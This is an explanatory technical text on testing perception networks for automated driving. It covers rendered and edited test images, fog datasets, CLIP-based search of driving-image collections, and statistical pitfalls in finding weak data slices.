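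The tester then renders the scene at smaller steps to locate the transition more precisely. The score at 4.0 metres is 55%, which is acceptable. The scores at 4.25 metres (43%) and 4.125 metres (49%) both fail, so the transition lies between 4.0 and 4.125 metres. The search takes eight images, or two hours at 15 minutes per image. A grid with steps of 12.5 centimetres over the whole range would take 33 images, or just over eight hours.

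The search refines only transitions that the coarse grid has already found. If a narrow lamp post hides the pedestrian's head at 2.1 metres, the network may fail there but pass at 1.5 and 2.5 metres, so the search doesn't test the positions between them. Testing random positions can find some of these missed failures. The transition also moves every time the network is retrained, so testers should keep the whole series of images, not just the one at 4.125 metres.

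### Thirty thousand pictures of one pedestrian

The largest of the team's sensitivity experiments used 29,697 images, each with one pedestrian on a city street. The pedestrian was one of two figures, one in black and the other in a yellow shirt. The program moved the figure along and across the street, turned it in steps of 45 degrees, changed the position of the sun and used three camera angles. At about six minutes per image, the rendering would have taken one server 124 days.

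The researchers tested two segmentation networks, DeepLabV3+ and Detectron2, which they had trained on real street scenes from Cityscapes. They scored each network by the share of the pedestrian's pixels it labelled as a person. This score does not count false alarms, so a network that labelled the entire image "person" would get 100%.

To measure occlusion, the program rendered the complete figure, then compared it with the part that remained visible behind trees and lamp posts. If the complete figure covers 4,000 pixels and 3,000 remain visible, the occlusion rate is 25%. On average, Detectron2's performance stayed stable up to an occlusion rate of about 35%, while DeepLabV3+'s began to drop after about 15%. These networks date from 2018 and 2019, so the results don't indicate how current networks would perform.

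The averages come from curves fitted to widely scattered points. Scores for single images ranged from 0% to 100%, and images with similar occlusion rates often had very different scores. The sun's position, the shadows and the direction the pedestrian faced all changed along with the occlusion. The occlusion rate also does not specify which part of the body is hidden. At 30%, a low wall could be hiding the legs, or a branch could be hiding the head and shoulders.

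The average can hide a condition in which the network fails, as it can with night pedestrians in a random test set. Suppose half the images with an occlusion rate of 30% are sunny and half are shaded. If the network labels 95% of a pedestrian's pixels correctly in sunlight and 45% in shade, the curve passes through 70% at that occlusion rate, although no image has that score.

The two networks also differed in the results by size in the image, where DeepLabV3+ did better on the figure in black and Detectron2 did better on the one in yellow. With only two figures, the cause could be the brightness of the clothes or any other difference between the figures. But the result is enough to reject a general rule that dark clothing is harder.

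Only 14.4% of the images, about 4,300, had an occlusion rate above 5%, which further weakens the two thresholds. The fitted curves also do not strictly measure sensitivity, because the other conditions varied. Testers can get closer to measuring it by comparing images that share the same figure, position and sun and differ only in the object in front.

The Intel team did this on a small scale by putting three different objects in front of the same pedestrian, who was standing on the road. In all three images, a segmentation network trained on rendered images found the person, except for the outstretched arms, but labelled the road under the person's feet as pavement. The researchers then plotted where people stood in the training data and found that they were concentrated in two narrow bands along the pavements. The network had probably learned that the ground beneath a person is pavement.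 No list of hazards would have led directly to this error, and other causes would have been harder to rule out with images of a real street.

### Imitating a camera

A renderer usually simulates a perfect pinhole camera, whose edges are sharper than those in any photograph. Hagn describes a sensor model that makes the picture worse in a controlled way. It starts from an image with a much larger range of brightness than a screen can show, and applies these steps in order:

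1. Blur spreads each point over its neighbours. Chromatic aberration shifts the colours slightly against each other, as a lens does when it bends red and blue light by different amounts, and leaves coloured fringes at edges.
2. Random noise with a chosen variance changes each pixel value.
3. Exposure control measures how the brightness values are distributed, turns the brightest part of the range white and maps the rest evenly to values from 0 to 255.
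4. Gamma correction lifts the dark areas. With a gamma of 2.2, a common setting, a pixel at 10% of full brightness gets the value 255 × 0.1^(1/2.2) = 90 instead of 26.

A saturation setting of about 2% washes out the sky but brings out more detail in the shade, where many pedestrians stand. Adding noise before gamma correction makes the noise more visible in dark areas, as in real pictures taken at night. The model simplifies noise by using the same variance everywhere, whereas noise in a real sensor also depends on how much light each element receives.

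In one experiment, the researchers raised the noise variance from 0 to 20 in steps of 1. A variance of 20 is a standard deviation of only about 4.5 levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. They tested three copies of DeepLabV3+, one trained on Cityscapes, one on Audi's A2D2 recordings and one on synthetic images. All three did worse at high noise, and the borders between objects became ragged. But as the noise increased, the copies trained on Cityscapes and on synthetic images improved at first, while the one trained on A2D2 got worse from the start.

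According to the researchers, the first two networks had seen slight noise in training, so a perfectly clean picture was unfamiliar to them. Their sensitivity to noise was therefore positive at low noise levels and negative at higher ones. A tester who compared only variance 0 with variance 5 might have concluded that noise does no harm.

### The physician in white

Rendering also lets testers swap one person for another. In another experiment, the Intel team rendered 2,640 images and ran SSD on them, a pedestrian detector from 2016 that they had trained on synthetic data. They counted only pedestrians who should have been easy to find, meaning those who were less than 25% hidden and whose bounding box was more than a tenth of the image in both width and height.

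The detector missed six figures at least once: a woman and a man in traditional Arab clothing, a woman in summer clothes, a paramedic in blue, a man in jeans and a jacket, and a physician in white. It missed the woman in summer clothes only a few times but never detected the physician.

The team suspected that the training data had lacked people like the physician and the two figures in Arab clothing, and recommended adding them. This is plausible, but the team did not test it by retraining the detector, and each figure is a single 3D model. The physician's white coat might have blended into pale walls, or the model might have had an unusual outline. A tester could give the physician a blue coat and put the white coat on a figure that the detector finds reliably. If the detector then misses that figure instead of the physician, the coat is the cause, but if it still misses only the physician,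 the cause is something else about the model.

Hagn and a colleague later tested detectors trained on real photographs, and tried to separate unfamiliar people from people who were simply hard to see. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a detector would find a rendered person, based on the person's size, distance, occlusion, contrast and position in the image. They then looked for people the detector missed even though the classifier predicted it would find them. They found 23 such figures for a detector trained on CityPersons, a set of pedestrian annotations for Cityscapes, and 15 for one trained on the larger EuroCity Persons dataset. Both detectors often missed a man in traditional Arab clothing and people who were sitting or kneeling, including children.

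That is more relevant to real cars than the SSD result, because these detectors were trained on images of real people. However, the classifier's training for predicting what is detectable relied on a network trained on rendered images. A figure could therefore be on the list because the detector's training hadn't covered such clothes or because the detector failed on the way the program renders them. Photographs of a few people in the same clothes and poses could show which explanation is right.

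### When a rendered failure predicts a real one

A domain gap is a difference between two kinds of image, such as rendered and recorded ones, that changes a model's performance. In the occlusion experiment, the two networks correctly labelled about 80–90% of the pedestrian's pixels on average, compared with about 95% in Cityscapes. Some of that difference may come from the rendering and some from harder scenes, but the averages don't show how much comes from each.

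The VALERIE researchers measured the gap mainly by training networks on rendered images and testing them on real ones. To tune the sensor model, they trained one network on rendered images and another on Cityscapes, then compared the two networks' scores on individual Cityscapes images. They used the earth mover's distance, which in its simplest form is the average absolute difference between the two lists of scores after each is sorted. If one network scores 65, 70 and 75 on three images and the other scores 50, 70 and 90, both average 70, but the distance is (15 + 0 + 15) / 3 = 10. They adjusted noise, blur and the other settings to reduce this distance, and the Cityscapes score of the network trained on rendered images rose by about 7%.

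The gap also depends on what a network has to recognise and where. For the class "person", a network trained on the full VALERIE dataset came within 1% of one trained on Cityscapes. Over all classes, no network trained on rendered data came close. Grau and Hagn compared networks trained on four synthetic datasets, and the one trained on VALERIE22 scored highest on three of five real datasets. It did noticeably worse on Mapillary Vistas, which contains many North American streets, whereas VALERIE22's houses and traffic signs are mainly European.

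These results all concern training. Testing requires that a detector that fails on a rendered image would also fail in the same situation on the road, and the researchers did not match individual failures in this way. Hagn nevertheless concludes that any weaknesses found with the improved images come from the network or its training data, not from the domain gap. This goes further than the measurements, because a dataset can be good for training thanks to its varied people and streets while its rendered skin or glass still causes errors that a photograph would not.

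A direct test would need pairs of real and synthetic images of the same scenes. For example, testers could record 200 real scenes, rebuild each one in the renderer and run the same detector on both versions.

| | Fails on the real image | Passes on the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the rendered image | 15 | 15 |
| Passes on the rendered image | 5 | 165 |

When the detector fails on a rendered image, it also fails on the matching real image in 15 of 30 cases (50%). When it passes on the rendered image, it fails on the real one in only 5 of 170 cases (3%). The rendered images are therefore a good guide to where testers should look, although half of the rendered failures do not occur on the real images, and a quarter of the real failures do not occur on the rendered ones. The totals alone, 30 rendered failures and 20 real ones, would not show this, because they could be the same if the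 failures were unrelated and only about three scenes failed in both versions.

Even without such pairs, some failures on rendered images are more credible than others. If a wall hides most of a pedestrian, or distance shrinks them to 12 pixels, the information would be missing from a photograph too. A failure that depends on the texture of a coat or the shine of a car's paint needs to be confirmed on a real photograph before anyone relies on it. A failure is also more credible if the detector succeeds on the same rendered scene without the disturbance. If it misses a pedestrian in fog but finds the same one in clear air, the way the pedestrian was rendered is less likely to be the cause, although the fog might still look wrong.

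Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, rate simulation as good for control and reproducibility but poor for covering rare events. These ratings are qualitative judgements, not measurements. A renderer can place an aeroplane on the road as easily as a car, but only if somebody thinks to include one, whereas a camera on a real road records whatever appears.

### Three calibrated fogs

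The more recent dataset *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applies the same principle on a larger scale. It shows 666 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, each in clear air and in three densities of fog, with identical traffic, light and reference boxes in all four versions. The dataset contains about 133,000 frames, and half of its scenes take place at night. It covers only four-wheeled vehicles, so it can't be used to measure how well a detector finds pedestrians.

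The camera fog follows a formula from atmospheric optics:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of light that gets through, the same e^(−3d/V) that gives the loss of contrast in fog. At the limit of visibility, t is 5%. If the fog has a brightness of 200, a dark car with a clear-air brightness of 40 then appears as 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 200 = 192, and the road beside it, with a clear-air brightness of 120, appears as 196. The difference shrinks from 80 levels to 4, which slight noise can hide.

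Panwar and colleagues ran a detector they had trained only on clear images, and also trained a separate detector for each fog density. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. The extinction coefficient describes how quickly fog removes light with distance, and is about 3 divided by the visibility.

| Fog | Visibility | Extinction per metre | mAP, trained on clear images | Recall, trained on clear images | mAP, trained on this fog |
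|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.692 | 0.623 | – |
| Light | 165 m | 0.018 | 0.561 | 0.558 | 0.693 |
| Moderate | 100 m | 0.030 | 0.459 | 0.440 | 0.716 |
| Dense | 50 m | 0.060 | 0.272 | 0.253 | 0.647 |

The measured sensitivity depends on the unit used for fog. For each metre of visibility lost, the first detector loses 0.0016 between light and moderate fog and 0.0037 between moderate and dense fog, so it appears to become more than twice as sensitive. For each 0.01 increase in extinction, it loses between 0.06 and 0.09 in every step, so the decline is nearly linear. A tester who describes fog only by visibility could mistake this steady decline for a sudden weakness in dense fog.

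The last column shows how much of the loss was due to the training data. Detectors trained on light or moderate fog did at least as well as the first detector did in clear air. In dense fog some of the loss remained, partly because the reference boxes include vehicles up to 100 metres away, twice the visibility. So a low score in fog does not prove that the image lacks the necessary information. Testers can check whether it does by training a detector on the same fog.

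Panwar and colleagues also tried removing the fog before detection. For light fog, a neural network they had trained restored the images far more faithfully than a simple method from 2009, with a similarity to the clear original of 26.4 decibels against 13.0. Yet the detector scored 0.609 on the network's images and 0.627 on those from the older method. The older method exaggerates contrast, which looks unnatural but evidently helps the detector find cars. Judging rendered test images by how closely they resemble photographs is risky for the same reason, since a network may depend on features that this comparison hardly measures.

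According to the FogDrive paper, results from its images need checking on real fog. Night scenes are an obvious place to start because the formula uses a single fog brightness for the whole image, but at night each headlight produces a bright halo and the fog between the lamps stays dark.

### Editing a hazard into a real scene

Testers can also begin with a recorded image and change only part of it. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used image-editing software to insert hazards, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle, into scenes from the nuScenes dataset. A vision-language model chose suitable scenes and checked the results. The benchmark contains 3,181 approved pairs of original and edited scenes. People inspected 168 of these pairs and accepted 163 (97%).

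The two scenes in a pair should differ only in the edit, so both keep the buildings, light and camera noise of the real image. This limits the domain gap to the inserted object and its edges. However, testers lose the graded control that a renderer provides, because each pair compares only a scene with the hazard and one without it. The editing program also has no exact 3D model of the scene, so the hazard's location has to be estimated separately.

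Luo and colleagues tested seven planners, not perception functions. The planned paths entered the hazard area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. These figures do not show whether a planner failed to recognise the hazard or recognised it and chose a bad path. The paths shifted by 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average after the edit, so the planners reacted to something in the new images, but rarely in a way that avoided the hazard.

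A tester could run a pedestrian detector on the same kind of pair. The reference boxes outside the edited area remain valid, so only the inserted pedestrian needs a new box. If the detector finds the new pedestrian but loses a cyclist on the other side of the street, she should first compare the pixels around the cyclist in both images, because the editing software may have altered them too. If it misses the inserted pedestrian, she can search recorded images, which have no edited edges, for a slice of similar people on which the detector performs poorly.

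## Searching recorded images for hazards and weak spots

A tester who needs pictures of real hazards may already have them. Suppose she has a list of hazards and 100,000 unlabelled driving images, about as many as in BDD100K, a public collection of stills from American dashcam videos. Some of the images show a low sun, a wet windscreen or a police officer directing traffic. She could pay annotators to go through them all, but as Rigoll points out, they would have to start again every time the developers added a hazard to the list. It would be much cheaper to search the images by typing a word such as "fog".

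### Pictures and phrases as vectors

CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021, makes this possible. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other does the same for a phrase. Most of the work below uses a version that produces vectors of 512 numbers.

OpenAI trained CLIP's two networks on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. In each training step, the networks convert a batch of images and texts into vectors, and the training program adjusts the networks' weights so that the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions and those of all other pairs do not. The vector of a photograph of a foggy road should then be close to that of the word "fog", even though nobody gave CLIP a list of weather conditions.

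Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction:

similarity = (x · y) / (length of x × length of y)

To get the numerator, we multiply the two vectors number by number and add the products. The whole fraction equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If each vector had two numbers instead of 512, the phrase "fog" might have the vector (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Three images whose vectors also have a length of 5 might then rank as follows.

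| Image | Vector | Calculation | Similarity to "fog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misty country road | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / 25 | 0.96 |
| Wet street | (5, 0) | (15 + 0) / 25 | 0.60 |
| Sunny motorway | (4, −3) | (12 − 12) / 25 | 0 |

The image vectors do not depend on the query, so the tester's computer calculates them only once. For each new phrase, it calculates one more vector and sorts the images.

### Where the list should end

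Sorting puts the best matches first but doesn't tell the tester whether 50 or 5,000 of the images show fog. A fixed minimum similarity does not work, because the values depend on the phrase. Rigoll and colleagues found that "road" and "sky" produced different ranges of values in the same collection, although both are visible in most driving images. They therefore calculate a separate cut-off for each query, using the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity:

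1. Calculate the distance between the phrase and every image, and sort the distances into a histogram with 100 bars.
2. Fit the sum of two bell curves to the histogram. The method assumes that the curve with the smaller average distance represents the matching images and the other curve represents the rest.
3. Put the cut-off where the two curves cross between their peaks, and return every image below it.

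The crossing point gives false matches and missed images equal weight. Suppose the matching images have an average distance of 0.74 and the others 0.78, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the groups are equally large, the curves cross at 0.76. If there are eight times as many other images, the crossing moves to about 0.755, and the method misses 7% of the matching images. If there are a thousand times as many, it moves to 0.743 and the method misses 39%, although CLIP separates the groups equally well in each case. So with equal weights, the method misses a larger share of a hazard's images the rarer the hazard is. A tester looking for a rare hazard should accept more false matches, which she can delete by hand.

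When very few images match, fitting two curves may fail. Rigoll and colleagues then fit a single bell curve and return everything more than two standard deviations below its average. They also use this fallback when the two-curve fit has a larger total error than the single curve, or when its parameters are more than twice as uncertain. They call the factor of two more or less arbitrary.

The fallback will return roughly 2,300 images from a collection of 100,000, whether the collection contains 10 matches or 1,000, because about 2.3% of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations below its average.

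The team tried the method on ACDC, a set of 8,012 driving images, each labelled as showing fog, night, rain, snow or clear daytime conditions. The best possible cut-off in the table is the one with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Finding it requires the correct labels, which a tester with an unlabelled collection does not have.

| Query | Images returned | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 at the best cut-off |
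|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snow" | 902 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| "fog" | 1,384 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| "rain" | 442 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "night" | 983 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

For "snow" and "night", the automatic cut-off is nearly as good as the best one. For "fog" it is too loose and lets in 400 images without fog, and for "rain" it is much too strict. The problem with rain is partly due to CLIP itself, since even the best cut-off reaches only 0.73. ACDC is also an easy test, because each hazard accounts for about one image in eight, a far larger share than in ordinary driving.

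The search for "traffic light" triggered the fallback. The team labelled the 1,000 highest-ranked images by hand. Among these, 83% of the images the search returned showed a traffic light, but it returned only 36% of the images that contained one.

The tester can estimate what a search missed in her own collection by checking a random sample of the images it rejected. If 3 of 300 sampled images show fog and the search rejected 98,000 in total, it missed about 980 foggy images, give or take several hundred.

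### A search system for driving images

In his dissertation, Rigoll builds a search system called Damast around CLIP. A single CLIP vector for a whole picture represents small objects poorly. If a stretch limousine is one of six cars in a street, the vector mostly reflects the street. Damast therefore runs a panoptic segmentation network, cuts out the cars, people and traffic signs, blackens the background and calculates a separate vector for each cut-out. A user can then choose the class "car", type "stretch limousine" and search only the cut-out cars.

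Damast can also search without using the pixels. It calculates where the sun was relative to the camera from the time, position and direction of travel. It uses the same position and OpenStreetMap, a public map, to work out whether a pedestrian crossing or a bridge should be in view. Users can chain these filters. In one example, Rigoll selected images with the sun ahead and about 20 degrees above the horizon, then sorted the cars in them by similarity to "underexposed". The top result showed a washed-out sky and dark cars under a bridge. The top result was suitable in all six chained searches he tried, but he did not check the lower-ranked results.

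Preparing an image took about 2 seconds on a single desktop computer, or 57 hours for 100,000 images, and each query then took a third of a second. Newer models that answer written questions about an image can interpret a request better, but they must process every image again for each new question. The vision-language model in SCOUT took 69 seconds per scene, so one question about 100,000 scenes would take a comparable computer 80 days.

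Fifteen people tested the CLIP part of Damast on 176,581 images from ACDC, BDD100K and KITTI. Each had 17 things to find, such as a roundabout, a distracted person or raindrops on the windscreen. They had up to three attempts at each task and saw ten results per attempt. They found a suitable image in 231 of 255 cases (91%), and a successful search took 28 seconds on average. Twelve of the 15 people never found a speed bump, which accounted for half of the 24 failures.

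This result is encouraging for a tester who needs one example of a hazard. But the participants judged for themselves whether an image was suitable, and finding one roundabout among 176,581 images is weak evidence of how many others the search would miss.

A test set needs many examples, so Rigoll also counted how many of the first 100 results were correct.

| Search | Correct among the first 100 |
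|---|---|
| Stop sign | 99 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 98 |
| Mercedes car | 96 |
| Overexposed image | 92 |
| Person in a red top | 83 |
| Traffic cone | 61 |
| Police officer | 59 |
| Snow-covered car | 55 |
| Stretch limousine | 11 |

Ten of the eleven limousines were among the first 50 results. The collection may contain hardly any others, or Damast may have failed to recognise them. Finding out which would require looking through the rest of the images.

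The searches by map and sun position used only KITTI, because Damast needs a recorded position and heading for each image. All 100 checked results for traffic lights were correct, as were 83 of 100 for pedestrian crossings. The sun was in the expected position in 397 of 400 images, and in the other three the car was in a garage. On long stretches of motorway, the nearest point in the map data can be too far away, so Damast misses the images taken there. It also cannot distinguish a car on a bridge from one under it.

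Search results can be repetitive too. A car waiting at a red light in the rain records the same wet windscreen hundreds of times, and CLIP will rank these frames about equally high. Rigoll suggests requiring a minimum distance in time or place between the chosen images.

### Labels for every image

A tester can also have CLIP label the whole collection once, for example by weather. She writes one caption per condition, and the program gives each image the most similar caption. Rigoll did this with the 4,000 images in the test part of ACDC and the captions "fog", "night", "rain", "snow" and "clear sky". CLIP labelled 94.1% of the images correctly. Its most common mistake was labelling snow as rain, which it did for 12.6% of the snow images, perhaps because snow had melted on the windscreen.

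Rain was the most difficult query for the automatic cut-off, but it was easy to label. CLIP labelled 99% of the rain images correctly, while the search returned 36% of them, and precision was 82% both times. This is probably because a search compares different images with one phrase, so an image can rank too low for reasons unrelated to rain. Labelling compares five phrases with the same image, so anything that lowers all five similarities equally does not change the label. A tester who searches for rain should therefore also give the program the alternative phrases.

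But this method gives every image exactly one label, even an image that fits none of the captions. ACDC assigns each image to one condition, whereas a frame in WildDash has 2.7 hazard tags on average. To label an image of a rainy night, the tester needs to ask separate questions, such as whether it is day or night and whether it is dry or wet.

Smaller details are much harder. In 2023, Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues tested whether CLIP could describe single pedestrians (*Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*). They cut pedestrians out of rendered scenes from the CARLA simulator and out of real images in Cityscapes and in RailSem19, which shows the view from trains and trams. To make the labels more reliable, they averaged the results over several phrasings of each caption, such as "a photo of a young man" and "a photo of a younger person".

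| Correct labels | CARLA (19,090 pedestrians) | Cityscapes (60) | RailSem19 (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 71% | 92% | 89% |
| Age group | 59% | 65% | 68% |
| Shirt colour | 45% | 78% | 66% |
| Trouser colour | 17% | 48% | 50% |

CLIP apparently named the most prominent colour in the picture, whether the question was about the shirt or the trousers. In CARLA, its answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.90.

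The better figures for real images call for some caution. Two people judged whether each answer was plausible, which is more lenient than comparing it with CARLA's ground truth. The real pedestrians also had to fill a box of at least 25,000 pixels, for example 100 wide and 250 high, so someone at the far end of a dark street would have been too small to include.

These figures all come from CLIP, a model from 2021. Models trained for one task can do far better at it. CLIP identified the correct one of 196 car models in 58% of pictures, while a network trained specifically on that dataset reached 97%. Newer general models will probably also improve on CLIP, but accuracy varies so much from one property to the next that a tester still has to check a sample of the labels from whichever model she uses.

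### Finding weak slices from past errors

Besides searching for images of a given hazard, the tester can look for what the detector's errors have in common.

One way to find weak spots is to let a program group the images by their vectors and pick out the groups with many errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues describe two such methods. Domino uses CLIP's vectors, while Spotlight uses values from inside the network under test. A person or a language model must then name each group, and the name can be wrong. If everyone in a weak group wears a red shirt and stands in the shade, an expert may blame the shirt even though the shade could be the cause.

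Testers can instead choose the properties first. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni and colleagues had a general vision model label the images by properties that safety experts might list for the ODD. A search program then checked the combinations of labels for slices with unusually many errors. The method recovered weaknesses in synthetic and real datasets and found some in publicly available models. Each weak slice is described in words, such as "child, partly hidden, dark clothing", so the tester knows what to photograph next.

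Wrong labels blur the result, and the 2025 method includes a correction for them. A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in general and 14% of those labelled "dark coat". A check of the labels shows that only 60% of these people really wear a dark coat. If the detector misses the other 40% at the ordinary rate, the true rate e for dark coats follows from

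0.14 = 0.6 × e + 0.4 × 0.05

which gives e = 20%. The weakness is considerably worse than the labels made it look.

The assumption about the wrongly labelled people is the weakest part. Deep shade may have led CLIP to label a pale coat as dark, and it may also cause the detector to miss the person wearing it. If the detector misses the mislabelled people as often as it misses people in dark coats, the miss rate for dark coats is 14% after all. A tester can check this by measuring the miss rate separately for the correctly and wrongly labelled people in her sample.

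No correction will help if the labels are very poor. In CARLA, only 7% of the pedestrians that CLIP labelled as wearing green trousers actually wore them. If a detector missed 20% of people in green trousers and 5% of everyone else, the slice labelled "green trousers" would have a miss rate of about 6%, too close to 5% for anyone to notice.

### The minivan and the snowplow

Slices found in this way describe one model. PromptAttack, from *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023), is an example. It describes subgroups in words, has a text-to-image program generate pictures of each one, and runs a classifier on those pictures instead of searching recorded images. Combinatorial testing keeps the number of descriptions manageable.

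In one subgroup of minivan images, the classifier VGG16 misclassified 25% as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, classified 99% of the images in the same subgroup correctly.

Results from one model are not a safe guide to another. A tester who worked only with VGG16 might have concluded that these minivans are difficult for networks in general, and one who worked only with ConvNeXt-B would have had no reason to suspect them. The images belong in the test set for both models, but VGG16 was the model that mistook a quarter of minivans for snowplows. Developers of another model should run their own test before spending months on that error.

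The pictures were also artificial, so the text-to-image program may have drawn some of the minivans oddly. The tester can enter the description of the weak subgroup into a CLIP search, collect real photographs that match it, and check whether the errors occur on those too.

### Images that the search misses too

A neural network used to find difficult images for another network may miss the same hazards. For example, if low contrast causes the detector to miss a pedestrian, the search network may miss the pedestrian too.

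Suppose a collection contains 1,000 images of a pedestrian in fog, 800 in thin fog and 200 in thick fog. The detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of the thin-fog images and 60% of the thick-fog images, 200 misses in all. A search for "pedestrian in fog" finds 90% of the thin-fog images but only 30% of the thick-fog images.

| | Images | Missed pedestrians | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, thin fog | 800 | 80 | 10% |
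| Whole collection, thick fog | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Whole collection, total | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Found by the search | 780 | 108 | 14% |

The test set makes the detector look better than it is and contains only 36 of the 120 failures in thick fog.

Rigoll raises this objection and answers it in three ways. A search program can use larger networks than a car can because it has more time. Damast spends 2 seconds on an image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. Users can also search for something that tends to accompany the hazard. When asked to find temporary lane markings, some participants searched for roadworks instead. Finally, the searches by sun and map don't use the image at all.

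He does not test whether the extra time helps, and there are reasons to doubt that it is enough. The version of CLIP in Damast shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so a pedestrian 60 pixels tall in an image 1,928 pixels wide ends up only 7 pixels tall. Cutting out single objects avoids this, but the segmentation network, itself a perception function, has to find the pedestrian first. A person it misses never gets a vector. Rigoll notes that the same goes for things that did not exist when the networks were trained, such as electric scooters.

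How serious the problem is depends on the query. A search for "fog" alone may favour the hard images, because thick fog is probably easier to recognise than thin fog. The problem arises when the tester searches for something the fog hides.

She can therefore search for the condition and leave the pedestrian out of the query. If she selects images by the sun's position, or by "fog" and a pedestrian crossing on the map, the results include crossings where neither network detects anybody. People then have to look through these images, ideally with the frames before and after. This search takes longer than typing "pedestrian in fog", but it is the only one of these searches that can find a pedestrian that both networks missed.

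### Weak slices that appear by chance

A program that examines enough slices will find some that look bad, even if the detector has no real weak spot. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians regardless of the conditions, and the tester has 1,350 pedestrians, each labelled by ten properties with three possible values. There are 120 ways to choose three of the properties and 27 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 3,240 slices of 50 pedestrians on average.

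In a slice of 50 people, the detector should miss two or three. The chance of eight or more misses is only 0.3%, but with 3,240 slices the tester can expect about ten such cases. Each has a miss rate of at least 16%, more than three times the true rate, and a description such as "woman, pale coat, wet road". The tester can easily think of a reason afterwards why pale coats and wet roads would cause misses, even though the high miss rate arose by chance.

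Requiring larger slices or a stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it also removes rare slices that are really weak. Testing on new images is a better check. The tester writes down the description of each suspicious slice and collects images of 100 new pedestrians who fit it. She can expect 5 misses if the slice was a chance finding, and 20 if the detector really misses 20% of such people. If she confirms a slice as weak only when the detector misses at least 12, she will confirm a chance finding about 0.4% of the time and reject the real weakness about 1% of the time.

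The new images have to come from other drives, and a person should confirm their labels. If CLIP mistook shade for dark coats in the first set, it will make the same mistake in the second, and the slice will pass the check even though its description is wrong.
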